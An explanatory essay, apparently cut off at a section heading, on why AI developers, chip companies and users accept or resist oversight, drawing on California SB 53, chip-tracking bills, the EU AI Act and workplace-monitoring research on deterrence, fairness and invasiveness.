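# Why AI developers, chip companies and users accept or resist oversight of compute and models

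## Who is monitored in AI, and what counts as accepting or resisting it?

Oversight of artificial intelligence means collecting and checking information about how people build AI systems, what hardware they run them on and what they use them for. Governments and outside testers do some of this work, and AI companies do a good deal of it themselves, monitoring their own staff and customers. The monitored party can be a developer such as OpenAI, a chipmaker such as Nvidia, a cloud provider, a business customer, a chatbot user or, under an international agreement, a state. The monitor is whoever collects or judges the information. An oversight regime is the set of rules on what the monitor may observe, for what purpose and with what consequences.

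Oversight of compute and models depends on the cooperation of the parties it covers. A developer knows more about its unreleased models than any agency does, and an exported chip may sit in a building that no inspector has ever visited. If monitored parties hide things, or persuade a legislature to repeal the rules, the monitor learns little. One explanation for why they accept some oversight and resist the rest is that people and organisations put up with monitoring they consider proper and fight monitoring they consider arbitrary. A simpler explanation is that they resist only the oversight that burdens them heavily. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart.

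### Laboratories, compute and deployment

Oversight of laboratories covers what a developer does internally, including which dangerous abilities it tests for, how it guards its models, and what has gone wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the main ways a regulator can get this information. Companies can disclose it voluntarily or under a legal duty, auditors can check companies against a standard, the law can protect whistleblowers, and officials can visit the site.

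California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mostly on written reports. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish its own plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes the state as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies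 the means to check their claims.

Here the developer is the monitored party, a state agency is the monitor, and the public can read what the company must publish. The developer risks trade secrets and staff time. The statute lets the developer black out trade secrets in published documents if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. The statute also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. On outside testing, a company need only summarise how far third-party evaluators took part. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that California released in November 2026, which are not law but would go much further. Independent testing would become compulsory through training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so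 a developer could lose the use of its product.

Compute means both the chips and data centres that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation they perform. Frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which gives monitors something physical to count. An oversight regime can track where the chips are, require cloud providers to check who is renting them, or require developers to report very large training runs.

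The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is an example of location tracking meant to catch the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to a defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. That could be a periodic audit at the customer's site, a signed statement from a trusted company that every chip is accounted for, or a location ping, in which the chip answers a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip. In mid-November 2026 the Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators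 were considering for their annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The monitored parties are the chip designer, the exporter and, ultimately, the foreign data centre. The designer could lose sales to customers who do not want the US government to know where their hardware is. The mechanisms might also slow the chips down or open new security holes in them, two possibilities that Huizenga's text orders Commerce to study.

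The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) matches the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must say how it estimated the total, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness. A developer that complies mostly gives up secrecy about the scale and timing of its next model.

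When oversight covers how people use a deployed model, the AI company becomes the monitor and its customers are monitored. A company that sells a model over the internet can see what customers ask and what the model answers. Suppose a customer asks for help breaking into a hospital's network. An automated classifier flags the conversation, an employee reads it, and the company suspends the account. The system has worked if the customer was a criminal. But if the hospital had hired the customer to test its defences, an honest professional has lost a tool they need for work, and a stranger has read confidential details about their client. Users can lose privacy, business secrets and access to the model, and most of the people whose conversations pass through the classifier have done nothing wrong.

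### Four responses

Willing compliance means doing what a rule requires because one thinks the rule is right, or at least reasonable. Grudging compliance means doing the same thing but being ready to stop if one safely could. Evasion means getting around a rule or its purpose while appearing to comply or hiding. Political opposition means openly trying to block, weaken or repeal a regime through lobbying, lawsuits, elections or diplomacy.

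The two main ways to evade oversight of compute are to lie about a data centre that the monitor knows of and to build a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared computing was what its owner said it was from checking that no undeclared computing exists. Some cases are borderline. A developer that stops training just short of California's threshold of 10^26 operations has broken no rule there, and whether it has evaded one depends on why it stopped. The drafters counted later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

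These responses can occur together. A hypothetical developer called Marram has revenue of $800 million and one model above California's threshold. Every three months it sends the state a complete summary of its internal risks, on time. It also pays lobbyists to get the summary requirement removed from the law, arguing that the work takes up scarce engineers. Marram can do both without being dishonest, but a researcher would classify it as accepting oversight by counting its filings and as resisting oversight by counting its lobbying payments. People inside the firm may also disagree. The head of safety may think the summaries useful, while the chief lawyer signs them only because violations carry civil penalties. If Marram began leaving its riskiest internal model out of the summaries, that would be evasion, even though its lobbying would look the same as before.

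Something similar may have happened over chip tracking. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the same measures "potentially infeasible". The story rests on Foster's word. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the story is a reason to consider separately what a company can do, what it will do and what its lobbyists say.

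### Legitimacy, self-interest and fear

For compliance, legitimacy means the monitored party's belief that the monitor is entitled to watch and should be obeyed, apart from any fear of penalties. Self-interest and fear are separate motives. A developer may welcome safety reports out of self-interest, because they reassure customers or burden a rival. Anderljung and colleagues rely on fear when they suggest that regulators could fine or publicly name developers that break the rules.

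Invented figures help separate the motives. Suppose the summaries cost Marram $300,000 a year, the penalty for a missing summary is $1 million, and the chance of detection is 40%. The expected penalty is $400,000, so a company that cares only about money will file. If budget cuts at the agency lower the chance of detection to 20%, the expected penalty falls to $200,000 and the same company will stop. If Marram keeps filing, it must have another reason. Obedience when cheating would save money is the strongest evidence of legitimacy, but it is seldom conclusive, because Marram may also be protecting its reputation, which is self-interest again.

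The public and AI developers may disagree about who is entitled to do what. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) examines whether the public accepts the power of AI, as when a system ranks speech or screens job applicants, rather than whether companies accept regulators. Following the political theorist David Beetham, Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. He argues that good performance alone does not secure legitimacy, since social media gave people vastly more access to speech and audiences and the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules.

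Abiri draws three principles from this. Institutions that people already recognise as authoritative should make the rules. Officials and companies should explain those rules in forms familiar to the people who live under them. Anyone affected by a decision should be able to get an impartial review and a real remedy. He cites Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, as a partial success. Its procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta holding such power.

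The paper is theoretical and relies on other people's research for its evidence. The most direct study it cites is a survey in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang. Respondents saw a policy as more legitimate when it was put into legal form, even when the policy was online censorship, though signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. The social media example is less decisive than Abiri suggests. Many people who distrusted the platforms kept using them, so the public too can comply and object at the same time.

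Oversight that companies consider legitimate can seem less legitimate to the public. Developers may tolerate Senate Bill 53 partly because they write their own safety plans under it, but a sceptical voter may think this lets companies judge their own safety. When he announced the November proposals, Governor Gavin Newsom compared leaving AI regulation to the companies to letting a fox guard a henhouse. The first recommendation is that the state set the baseline standards.

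Several features of a monitoring regime may affect how legitimate it seems to those it monitors. Procedural fairness is how fair the process seems, regardless of its result. It depends on whether the monitor is consistent, accurate and unbiased, hears the monitored party's side and corrects mistakes. Voice is a real chance to influence the design or use of monitoring before decisions are made. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to consult chip companies before recommending a mechanism, but this would give them voice only if their comments could change the recommendation.

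Transparency is how much monitored parties know about what the monitor collects, why, and how it uses the information. It doesn't include telling outsiders, which is public disclosure. Purpose fit is how closely the information matches a stated purpose that the monitored party can recognise as proper. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* reports that an optional Nvidia program tracks the health and inventory of a customer's chips, and can also estimate where they are by timing messages to Nvidia's servers. A customer who installed it to spot failing hardware and later found out about the location estimates could object that they hadn't been told and that the estimates didn't fit that purpose.

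Invasiveness is how broad, detailed and unrestricted the monitoring is, and how little control the monitored party has over it. A log of every program a chip runs is more invasive than a monthly location check, but it would also reveal far more about dangerous uses.

### Why look at workplaces?

Very few companies build frontier models, and most rules for them are only a year or two old, so researchers can't compare hundreds of AI developers under different regimes. But they have studied workplaces for decades, including electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. There they can compare large numbers of workers who differ in how closely they are monitored and whether they have a say in the system. They can also ask workers whether the monitoring seems fair and then check whether those workers follow the rules.

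The main doubt is whether workplace findings apply to corporations. A worker can feel insulted or anxious, and usually has little power over the system beyond complaining or leaving. A corporation has lawyers, lobbyists and shareholders, and can treat a fine as an expense. The findings may partly apply because people still make a corporation's decisions, but evidence from companies is needed to show this.

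Workplace studies often report their results as correlation coefficients, written r, which measure how closely two things move together on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate r, a researcher measures how far each person's two scores are above or below their averages, in standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores), then multiplies each person's two distances and averages the products. An r of 1 means the plotted scores lie exactly on a rising line, 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and a negative value means one score tends to fall as the other rises.

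Squaring a correlation, r, gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other. If fairness ratings and rule-following correlate at r = 0.2, differences in perceived fairness account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences in rule-following. The other 96% goes with other things, including chance and measurement error. Among the half of the workforce that rates the monitoring as fairer, 50 in 100 would be above the midpoint for rule-following if there were no correlation. With r = 0.2 and scores that follow the usual bell curve, about 56 in 100 would be. That difference might matter to an employer with ten thousand staff, but perceived fairness would be a poor guide to what any one person will do.

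A correlation does not prove causation. Fair monitoring may make workers more obedient, but workers who already obey the rules may also have less reason to resent monitoring, and a good manager may both increase obedience and reduce resentment. When the same person answers both survey questions on the same day, a bad mood may also lower both ratings. Experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of monitoring avoid most of these problems.

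## Does being watched make people follow the rules?

Deterrence theory offers a simple answer: people follow a rule when breaking it would probably cost them more. Marram, the hypothetical developer, filed its $300,000 safety summaries for as long as the expected penalty for skipping them was higher than $300,000. But people also follow rules when nobody is likely to catch them, so a realistic model needs a term for their own willingness. In such a model, a monitored party complies when

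c ≤ pF + m

Here c is the cost of following the rule, p is the chance that the monitor detects a violation, and F is the penalty. The last term, m, is the party's own willingness to follow the rule, measured as the most it would pay to do so if there were no chance of being caught. Legitimacy is part of m, along with conscience and habit.

Monitoring raises the chance that someone who breaks a rule will be caught, and so raises the expected penalty. It may also weaken people's own motivation to comply, because someone who used to obey out of loyalty may take the monitoring as a sign of distrust and stop bothering. Monitoring therefore increases compliance only if the increase in the expected penalty has a larger effect than the loss of motivation.

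### When watching helps and when it backfires

Suppose the penalty for a missing summary is $1 million and the state has a 10% chance of noticing one, so the expected penalty is $100,000. Marram's managers think the rule is reasonable and would pay $250,000 to follow it even if no one could catch them. Marram would therefore spend up to $350,000 to comply. It files the summary, which costs $300,000, but it would ignore a duty that cost $450,000.

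Now the state sends inspectors to compare the summaries with Marram's internal records. The chance of detection rises to 40% and the expected penalty to $400,000. The managers resent the inspections, so their willingness falls to $100,000. The expected penalty and willingness now total $500,000. The monitoring has helped despite the resentment, because Marram keeps filing and would also obey the $450,000 duty.

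Suppose instead that the state makes Marram's engineers log their activities every hour, but officials seldom read the logs. The chance of detection rises only to 15% and the expected penalty to $150,000, while willingness again falls to $100,000. The total of $250,000 is less than a summary costs, so Marram stops filing. The managers resented the logs as much as the inspections, but the logs added only $50,000 to the expected penalty, compared with $300,000 for the inspections.

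The size of the penalty matters too. If it were $300,000 instead of $1 million, the inspections would add only $90,000 to the expected penalty, less than the $150,000 they cost in goodwill. Monitoring is most likely to backfire when it is intrusive and the penalties are weak.

If the simpler, cost-based explanation of compliance is right, m is small or hardly changes, and more monitoring never reduces compliance. If the fairness explanation is right, m is substantial and depends on how the monitor behaves. Researchers can't observe m directly, but they can check whether people break more or fewer rules when someone is watching.

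### Average effects at work

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. It includes 63 studies, selected from some 9,600 search results, with 70 separate samples of people. Some of the studies were experiments that monitored only some participants. Others compared monitored and unmonitored groups, or asked employees how much monitoring they experienced. Besides satisfaction, stress and performance, the meta-analysis covers counterproductive work behaviour, which means deliberately violating an organisation's norms, for example by working slowly or wasting its resources.

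*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a 2020 preprint by Ravid, White and colleagues, combines 73 samples totaling 17,512 people, including samples from unpublished theses and conference papers. Part of the analysis compares monitored people with unmonitored people, as most of the studies in the other review do. It also corrects the correlations for unreliable measurement, which makes them slightly larger.

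The table gives the average correlations with monitoring. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of averages that fit the data.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) overall; 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) on core tasks |
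| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | no separate result |

Employers often install monitoring to improve performance, but the preprint and the version the same team later published differ on whether it does. In the preprint, monitored people did slightly better at their core tasks but not at contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. The published version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023), used a larger set of studies and found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. This agrees with Siegel and colleagues, whose interval allows for at most a very small average benefit.

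Counterproductive behaviour, the outcome closest to rule-breaking, increases slightly with monitoring. The correlation is 0.09, which means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the differences in behaviour. In the more heavily monitored half of a workforce, about 53 people in 100 would be above the midpoint for rule-breaking, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

The workers or their colleagues reported this behaviour, so the result doesn't simply reflect cameras and software catching more violations. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees see monitoring as a breach of the relationship with their employer and misbehave to get even, an idea they trace to a 1993 paper by the economist Bruno Frey. Their estimate rests on only 11 samples, though, and they hadn't planned to include this outcome until a reviewer suggested it.

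The evidence on stress is firmer. Both teams found that monitored people tended to be more stressed, and Ravid and colleagues found this for every stated purpose of monitoring that they could test. In Siegel's review, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and 0.00 in laboratory studies. A likely reason is that laboratory monitoring lasts minutes and has no consequences, while a worker's pay may depend on what the software records. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. But the jobs employers choose to monitor may also have been more stressful in the first place.

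In the deterrence model, the stress of being monitored gives a worker no direct reason to break the rules, because she suffers it whether or not she follows them. It does give her a reason to complain, join a campaign against the monitoring or look for another job. Something similar may be true of companies. A developer can't make inspections less disruptive by breaking the rules being checked, but it can lobby to end the inspections. Burdensome monitoring could therefore produce political opposition without much evasion.

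### Why the studies disagree

Results vary widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour has a standard deviation of 0.16 across studies, nearly twice the average correlation. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less rule-breaking in almost three settings out of ten. The average correlation with performance is close to zero, partly because monitoring seems to help in some settings and do harm in others. *The Invisible Eye?*, a study in *Personnel Psychology*, reports one favourable case, in which call-centre employees who were assessed at shorter intervals handled calls better.

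The results vary partly because monitoring covers so many practices, including a camera over a till, a weekly report on typing speed and software that reads private messages. Ravid and colleagues found signs that something other than the mere presence of monitoring was changing the results in about 81% of the relationships they tested. The stated purpose of the monitoring and its invasiveness both seem to matter, but neither explains most of the variation. The results are also hard to interpret because, according to Siegel and colleagues, researchers have no validated measure of how much monitoring a person experiences and many studies invent their own.

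The effect of monitoring probably also depends on which behaviour employers want to change. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of electronic monitoring of hospital hand-washing, reasoning that hand-washing is a single, well-defined act and ordinary work is not. This made sense for a review of work in general, but it removed some of the studies most relevant to rule-following. One of the field experiments they kept also concerned something easy to measure, the fuel that airline captains used. Captains saved fuel especially when they had a set limit to meet.

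Many rules for AI developers, like rules about hand-washing, require a clearly defined action, such as reporting a critical safety incident within 15 days. Thorough safety testing is much harder to define, and a monitor that checks only the reporting deadline may draw effort away from the testing. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Stanton and Julian in which people concentrated on the monitored parts of their work and neglected the rest.

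The field studies also leave cause and effect unclear. All but one of the 11 samples on counterproductive behaviour came from the field, where employers, not researchers, usually decide who is monitored. An employer may install cameras because staff are stealing, and a survey could then find more theft where there are cameras even if the cameras prevented some of it. Simple, repetitive jobs are also the easiest for employers to monitor, and people may dislike those jobs whether or not they are monitored. Researchers could allow for this if they knew how employers decide to install monitoring, but Siegel and colleagues found no research on that.

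The studies may also be a poor guide to how highly paid engineers at an AI company would react to software that recorded their access to a model. Many of the participants were students or clerical workers, most studies took place in laboratories or call centres, and half of the research dates from 2009 or earlier.

### Handing responsibility to the monitor

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, a Harvard Business Review article, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) describe a survey of more than 100 employees in the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The researchers then ran an experiment to test whether monitoring causes rule-breaking.

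In the experiment, another 200 employees worked through several tasks, and the researchers warned half of them that electronic surveillance was in place. Everyone then had a chance to cheat, and those who had been warned were more likely to do so. The article doesn't give the cheating rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. People behave well partly because of rewards and punishments and partly because of their own moral standards. Someone under surveillance may unconsciously come to feel that keeping them honest is the monitor's job. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The academic version, *Stripped of agency* (2023), links this to moral disengagement, psychologists' term for the ways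 people excuse themselves from their own standards.

If this is right, m can fall without any resentment. A worker may consider the monitoring legitimate and still assume that the software would have flagged anything serious. Staff at an AI developer could make the same mistake about a regulator by treating its silence after a safety report as approval. Making oversight more legitimate might not prevent this mistake, and might even encourage it.

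The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that surveillance increased cheating in the experiment. The researchers could choose whom to tell about the surveillance, but not who would feel responsible. For that they had to rely on participants' own accounts, and people who have cheated have a motive to say that someone else was in charge.

Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator dealt with participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt they had been treated justly were less likely to cheat. This supports the fairness explanation, but withholding promised money makes people poorer as well as treating them unfairly, so some participants may have cheated to make up the loss. The experiment also changed how the employer behaved in general, so it doesn't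 show that people cheat less when the monitoring itself is fairer, for example because they can appeal against its findings.

The team accept that monitoring can deter specific offences when punishment follows quickly, as with theft by restaurant workers. Fortune (2023) quotes one of them, David Welsh, as saying that surveillance makes people break rules more "in some circumstances". Their article mentions no punishment for participants who cheated in the experiment. If there was none, surveillance could lower m but could hardly raise pF, so the deterrence model would predict that it would backfire.

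In an interview with Brink News, Thiel described the correlation between monitoring and employee deviance as strong, but the average correlation in the wider literature is only 0.09. Siegel and colleagues included research by Thiel's team when they calculated that average, so the two findings are not independent.

### Control as a sign of distrust

Economists have studied the loss of willingness with games played for real money. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) uses a game with two players, a principal, who is like an employer, and an agent, who is like an employee. The principal first decides whether to set a minimum for how much the agent must do. The agent then chooses how much to do for the principal, at some cost to themselves.

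Most agents did less for a principal who set a minimum than for one who didn't. When Kosfeld and Falk asked how the decision to set a minimum felt, most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a signal of distrust. But a stricter minimum did not always leave the principal worse off than a milder one.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that, with no minimum, six out of ten agents give 30 points and four give nothing, for an average of 18. The principal then sets a minimum of 10. The four selfish agents now give 10, but the six generous ones are offended and give only 15, so the average drops to 13. If the principal instead sets the minimum at 20, everyone must give at least 20, which is more than the original average of 18. The generous agents may be just as offended, but they can't respond by giving less than 20.

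Setting a minimum is different from monitoring, because agents in the game cannot cheat by going below the minimum. They can still withdraw the effort they would have made beyond it. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be anything it does without a legal duty, such as giving outside testers more time with a model or telling a regulator about a problem that falls short of a reportable incident. A regulator that depends on such voluntary help has more to lose from seeming distrustful than one that can demand everything it needs.

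Later experiments found a smaller effect. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the game four times with 476 people, using low and medium minimums. Agents again held back when the principal controlled them, but usually not by enough to cancel the benefit of control. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

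The same team also gave people the questionnaire from the original research, which asks how motivated they would be in various imaginary work situations. This time, as in the original research, people said control would put them off, although it did so much less in the game. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. With no money at stake, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits.

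People seem to express more resentment when it costs them nothing. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask workers how they would react to monitoring, and about companies' predictions that a new rule would destroy their willingness to cooperate. It also gives some support to the cost-based explanation, because the participants disliked control but that dislike influenced their actions less once they had money to lose.

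### Different people under the same monitoring

Players in a laboratory know that they are in an experiment and will probably never meet again. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested deterrence at a US telemarketing company whose staff phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit. The study covered 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. The researchers varied the amount of monitoring and looked at whether employees took advantage when there was less.

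Many of the employees behaved as "rational cheaters", people who break a rule whenever they stand to gain more than they are likely to lose. Many others did not react to the changes in monitoring at all. How employees responded was related to how they felt the company treated them in general.

In the deterrence model, the rational cheaters are people with a low m, whose behaviour depends on the expected penalty, pF. Some of those who did not react to monitoring may have had an m high enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, so the chance of detection made no difference to them. Others may have cheated however closely the company watched, because the gain was larger than any penalty they expected. The link with how people felt the company treated them fits the fairness explanation, but people who feel loyal to a company may also judge its behaviour more kindly.

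Each explanation of compliance can therefore be true of different people in the same workplace. An employer with hundreds of telephone staff can choose the amount of monitoring that works best on average and tolerate some cheating. A regulator of frontier AI has only a few companies to watch, and a single rational cheater among them could do serious harm. Setting the chance of detection only high enough for companies that are willing to comply would be risky.

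## Which features make monitoring seem fair to workers?

How staff at the telemarketing company reacted to monitoring depended partly on how they felt the company treated them. To act on this, an employer needs to know which features make monitoring seem fair to workers. These may include its purpose, its scope, how much control workers have over it, how openly the employer explains it, and whether anyone listens to objections.

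Many of these features also change how much of a burden monitoring is. An employer who lets staff turn off a camera at lunch shows them respect, but also records them for an hour less. Staff who approve may be responding to the respect or to the reduced recording. Explanations and courtesy make it easier to separate fairness from burden, because they don't change the amount of monitoring.

### What counts as a fair procedure

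Research on procedural justice, the usual academic term for procedural fairness, began in the 1970s with courtroom disputes. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and ways of settling them. They distinguished decision control, the power to shape the outcome directly, from process control, the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. People in mediation keep decision control because they can reject a settlement, while people at a trial give it up but keep process control because each side presents its own case. A strong majority of the students thought the trial-like procedure was fairest.

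According to MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), Thibaut and Walker believed people valued process control because it improved their chances of a good result. This is close to the cost-based explanation of compliance, since it treats a fair hearing as a means to an end. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner records her as too slow. Decision control would let her reject the record, while process control would let her tell the manager that the scanner kept freezing, which might save her bonus.

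In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of what makes a procedure fair. Tyler's *What is procedural justice* gives his six rules as consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, correctability, representation and ethicality. In the warehouse, consistency would mean the same speed target for everyone on the shift. Suppressing bias would mean that the manager doesn't save the reports for people he dislikes. Accuracy would mean that the scanner counts correctly, and correctability would mean that a worker can get a wrong figure changed. Representation would give workers some say in how the company uses the scanners. Ethicality would rule out methods that offend ordinary morals, such as a hidden camera in the changing room.

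Tom Tyler and Allan Lind offered a different explanation of why process matters, which has been the leading one since the late 1980s. They argued that people depend on groups that could exploit or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. People take neutral, trustworthy and polite treatment by an authority as a sign that the group values them, and rude treatment as a sign that it doesn't. If this is right, a worker may resent an unexplained camera even if it never records anything that could hurt her.

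MacCoun's main example is a court reform in New Jersey. The state made arbitration compulsory but not binding for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, expecting to save court time. Instead, private settlements fell from 92% of cases to 45%, as people chose a hearing over a deal. In surveys, litigants rated telling their side above winning or keeping costs down. Money may still have influenced their choice, because arbitration made a hearing quicker and cheaper than a trial.

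MacCoun reports that fair process has less effect on people who identify strongly with a smaller group and only weakly with the wider one. It also matters less to people who already hold a firm moral view of the right result. In research by Linda Skitka and a colleague, people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair even if the trial was conducted properly. Similarly, consulting an employee first will probably not change her mind if she believes that reading private messages is morally wrong.

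### The purpose of the monitoring

The 2020 preprint by Ravid and colleagues gives the broadest comparison of features. The table shows average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The four rows about the purpose of monitoring compare monitored people with unmonitored people. The other rows compare people whose monitoring had more of a feature with people whose monitoring had less. "Attitudes" combines ratings of fairness, satisfaction, commitment and similar things.

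| Feature of the monitoring | Outcome | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| For performance, profit or preventing losses | Attitudes | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 9 |
| For administration or safety | Attitudes | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 3 |
| For employees' development | Attitudes | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.61) | 3 |
| No stated purpose | Attitudes | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | 3 |
| More invasive | Attitudes | −0.17 (−0.25 to −0.08) | 17 |
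| More invasive | Fairness | −0.16 (−0.29 to −0.02) | 9 |
| More control for the worker | Attitudes | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.36) | 10 |
| More control for the worker | Fairness | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.41) | 7 |
| More transparent | Attitudes | 0.24 (0.10 to 0.39) | 13 |
| More transparent | Fairness | 0.22 (0.04 to 0.41) | 8 |

People disliked monitoring meant to judge their performance, and were neutral or slightly positive about monitoring for administration or safety, such as body cameras for police officers. The intervals for these two purposes don't overlap, but the safety figure comes from only three studies. Three studies are also too few to say whether people welcome monitoring for their own development, or how much they mind monitoring when they are given no reason for it.

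The difference between performance and safety monitoring fits both explanations of compliance. A worker may think safety is a more appropriate reason to watch her than profit. But employers often tie performance monitoring to rewards and punishments, so she can also lose a bonus or her job because of it.

In a survey of 257 call-centre representatives, those who thought the company monitored calls to help them develop their skills, rather than to control them, felt that their managers treated them with more respect. Whether the feedback from monitoring was timely, specific and constructive made no detectable difference to how respected they felt.

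A stricter test, *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025), asked blue-collar workers at 29 industrial organisations in south-west Germany which of 15 monitoring practices their company used. The workers also rated how much the data helped them develop, how much it put them under pressure, and how satisfied, engaged and stressed they were. The paper gives the sample as 391 questionnaires in the text but 365 workers in the abstract. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a prediction.

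Workers were more stressed in organisations with more monitoring, and a developmental purpose did not weaken that link. Contrary to the prediction, heavy monitoring was more strongly linked to low satisfaction in organisations whose staff saw the monitoring as more developmental. A controlling purpose did not reliably worsen the effects of monitoring.

Purpose mattered somewhat to these workers. Within organisations, stress correlated more strongly with feeling pressured by the data (0.40) than with the number of monitoring practices (0.13). But stressed people may be more likely to feel pressured, and each worker reported both stress and pressure in the same survey.

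Siegel and colleagues suggest that the purpose of monitoring may matter less in Germany, where the law already restricts what employers can monitor. They also suspect that some earlier findings were false positives, because researchers tend to publish interactions of this kind only when they find them. The sample of 29 organisations may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. *Electronic Monitoring of Employees* (Siegel, 2022), a doctoral dissertation with an earlier version of the same survey, had concluded that purpose plays an important role in how employees perceive monitoring, based partly on other studies, including one on how monitoring affects an employer's appeal to job applicants. Purpose may well change what people think of monitoring without changing how they feel after months of working under it.

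### Relevance and scope

An employer with a good reason to monitor can still collect too much. *Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice* (Alge, 2001) reports an experiment in which temporary workers did web-based tasks under different levels of computer surveillance. The experiment varied whether the surveillance covered only job-relevant activities and whether the workers had a say in it. Limiting surveillance to job-relevant activities and giving workers a say both made it feel less like an invasion of privacy and made the procedure seem fairer.

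Relevance seems to matter more than the number of things an employer records. In the studies that Ravid and colleagues combined, the number of ways an employer watched each person had almost no correlation with fairness (−0.04, interval −0.20 to 0.12). People who were monitored in more ways felt they had less autonomy, but only three studies measured this. A delivery driver might accept a van that records its speed, route and fuel use, because all three concern the driving, but object to a single microphone in the cab.

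More surprisingly, people were not clearly more negative about monitoring of their bodies or whereabouts than about monitoring of their tasks. This may be because researchers have rarely studied the most personal targets, such as emotions and heart rate. In *Monitoring what and how*, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015) surveyed 190 student workers and found lower job satisfaction and commitment among those whose employers watched them closely through cameras, data entry, and recordings of chats and phone calls. Those methods include both personal and task-related monitoring, so the study doesn't show which kind people mind more.

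Workers may also dislike continuous monitoring more than periodic monitoring. Continuous monitoring correlated with attitudes at −0.22, and periodic monitoring at 0.00, but the intervals overlap widely, and with six and seven studies the difference could be chance. In AI, a regulator might learn roughly as much about the size of a training run from a quarterly figure on computing use as from a live feed, but the live feed would also expose the developer's working habits.

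### Control over collection

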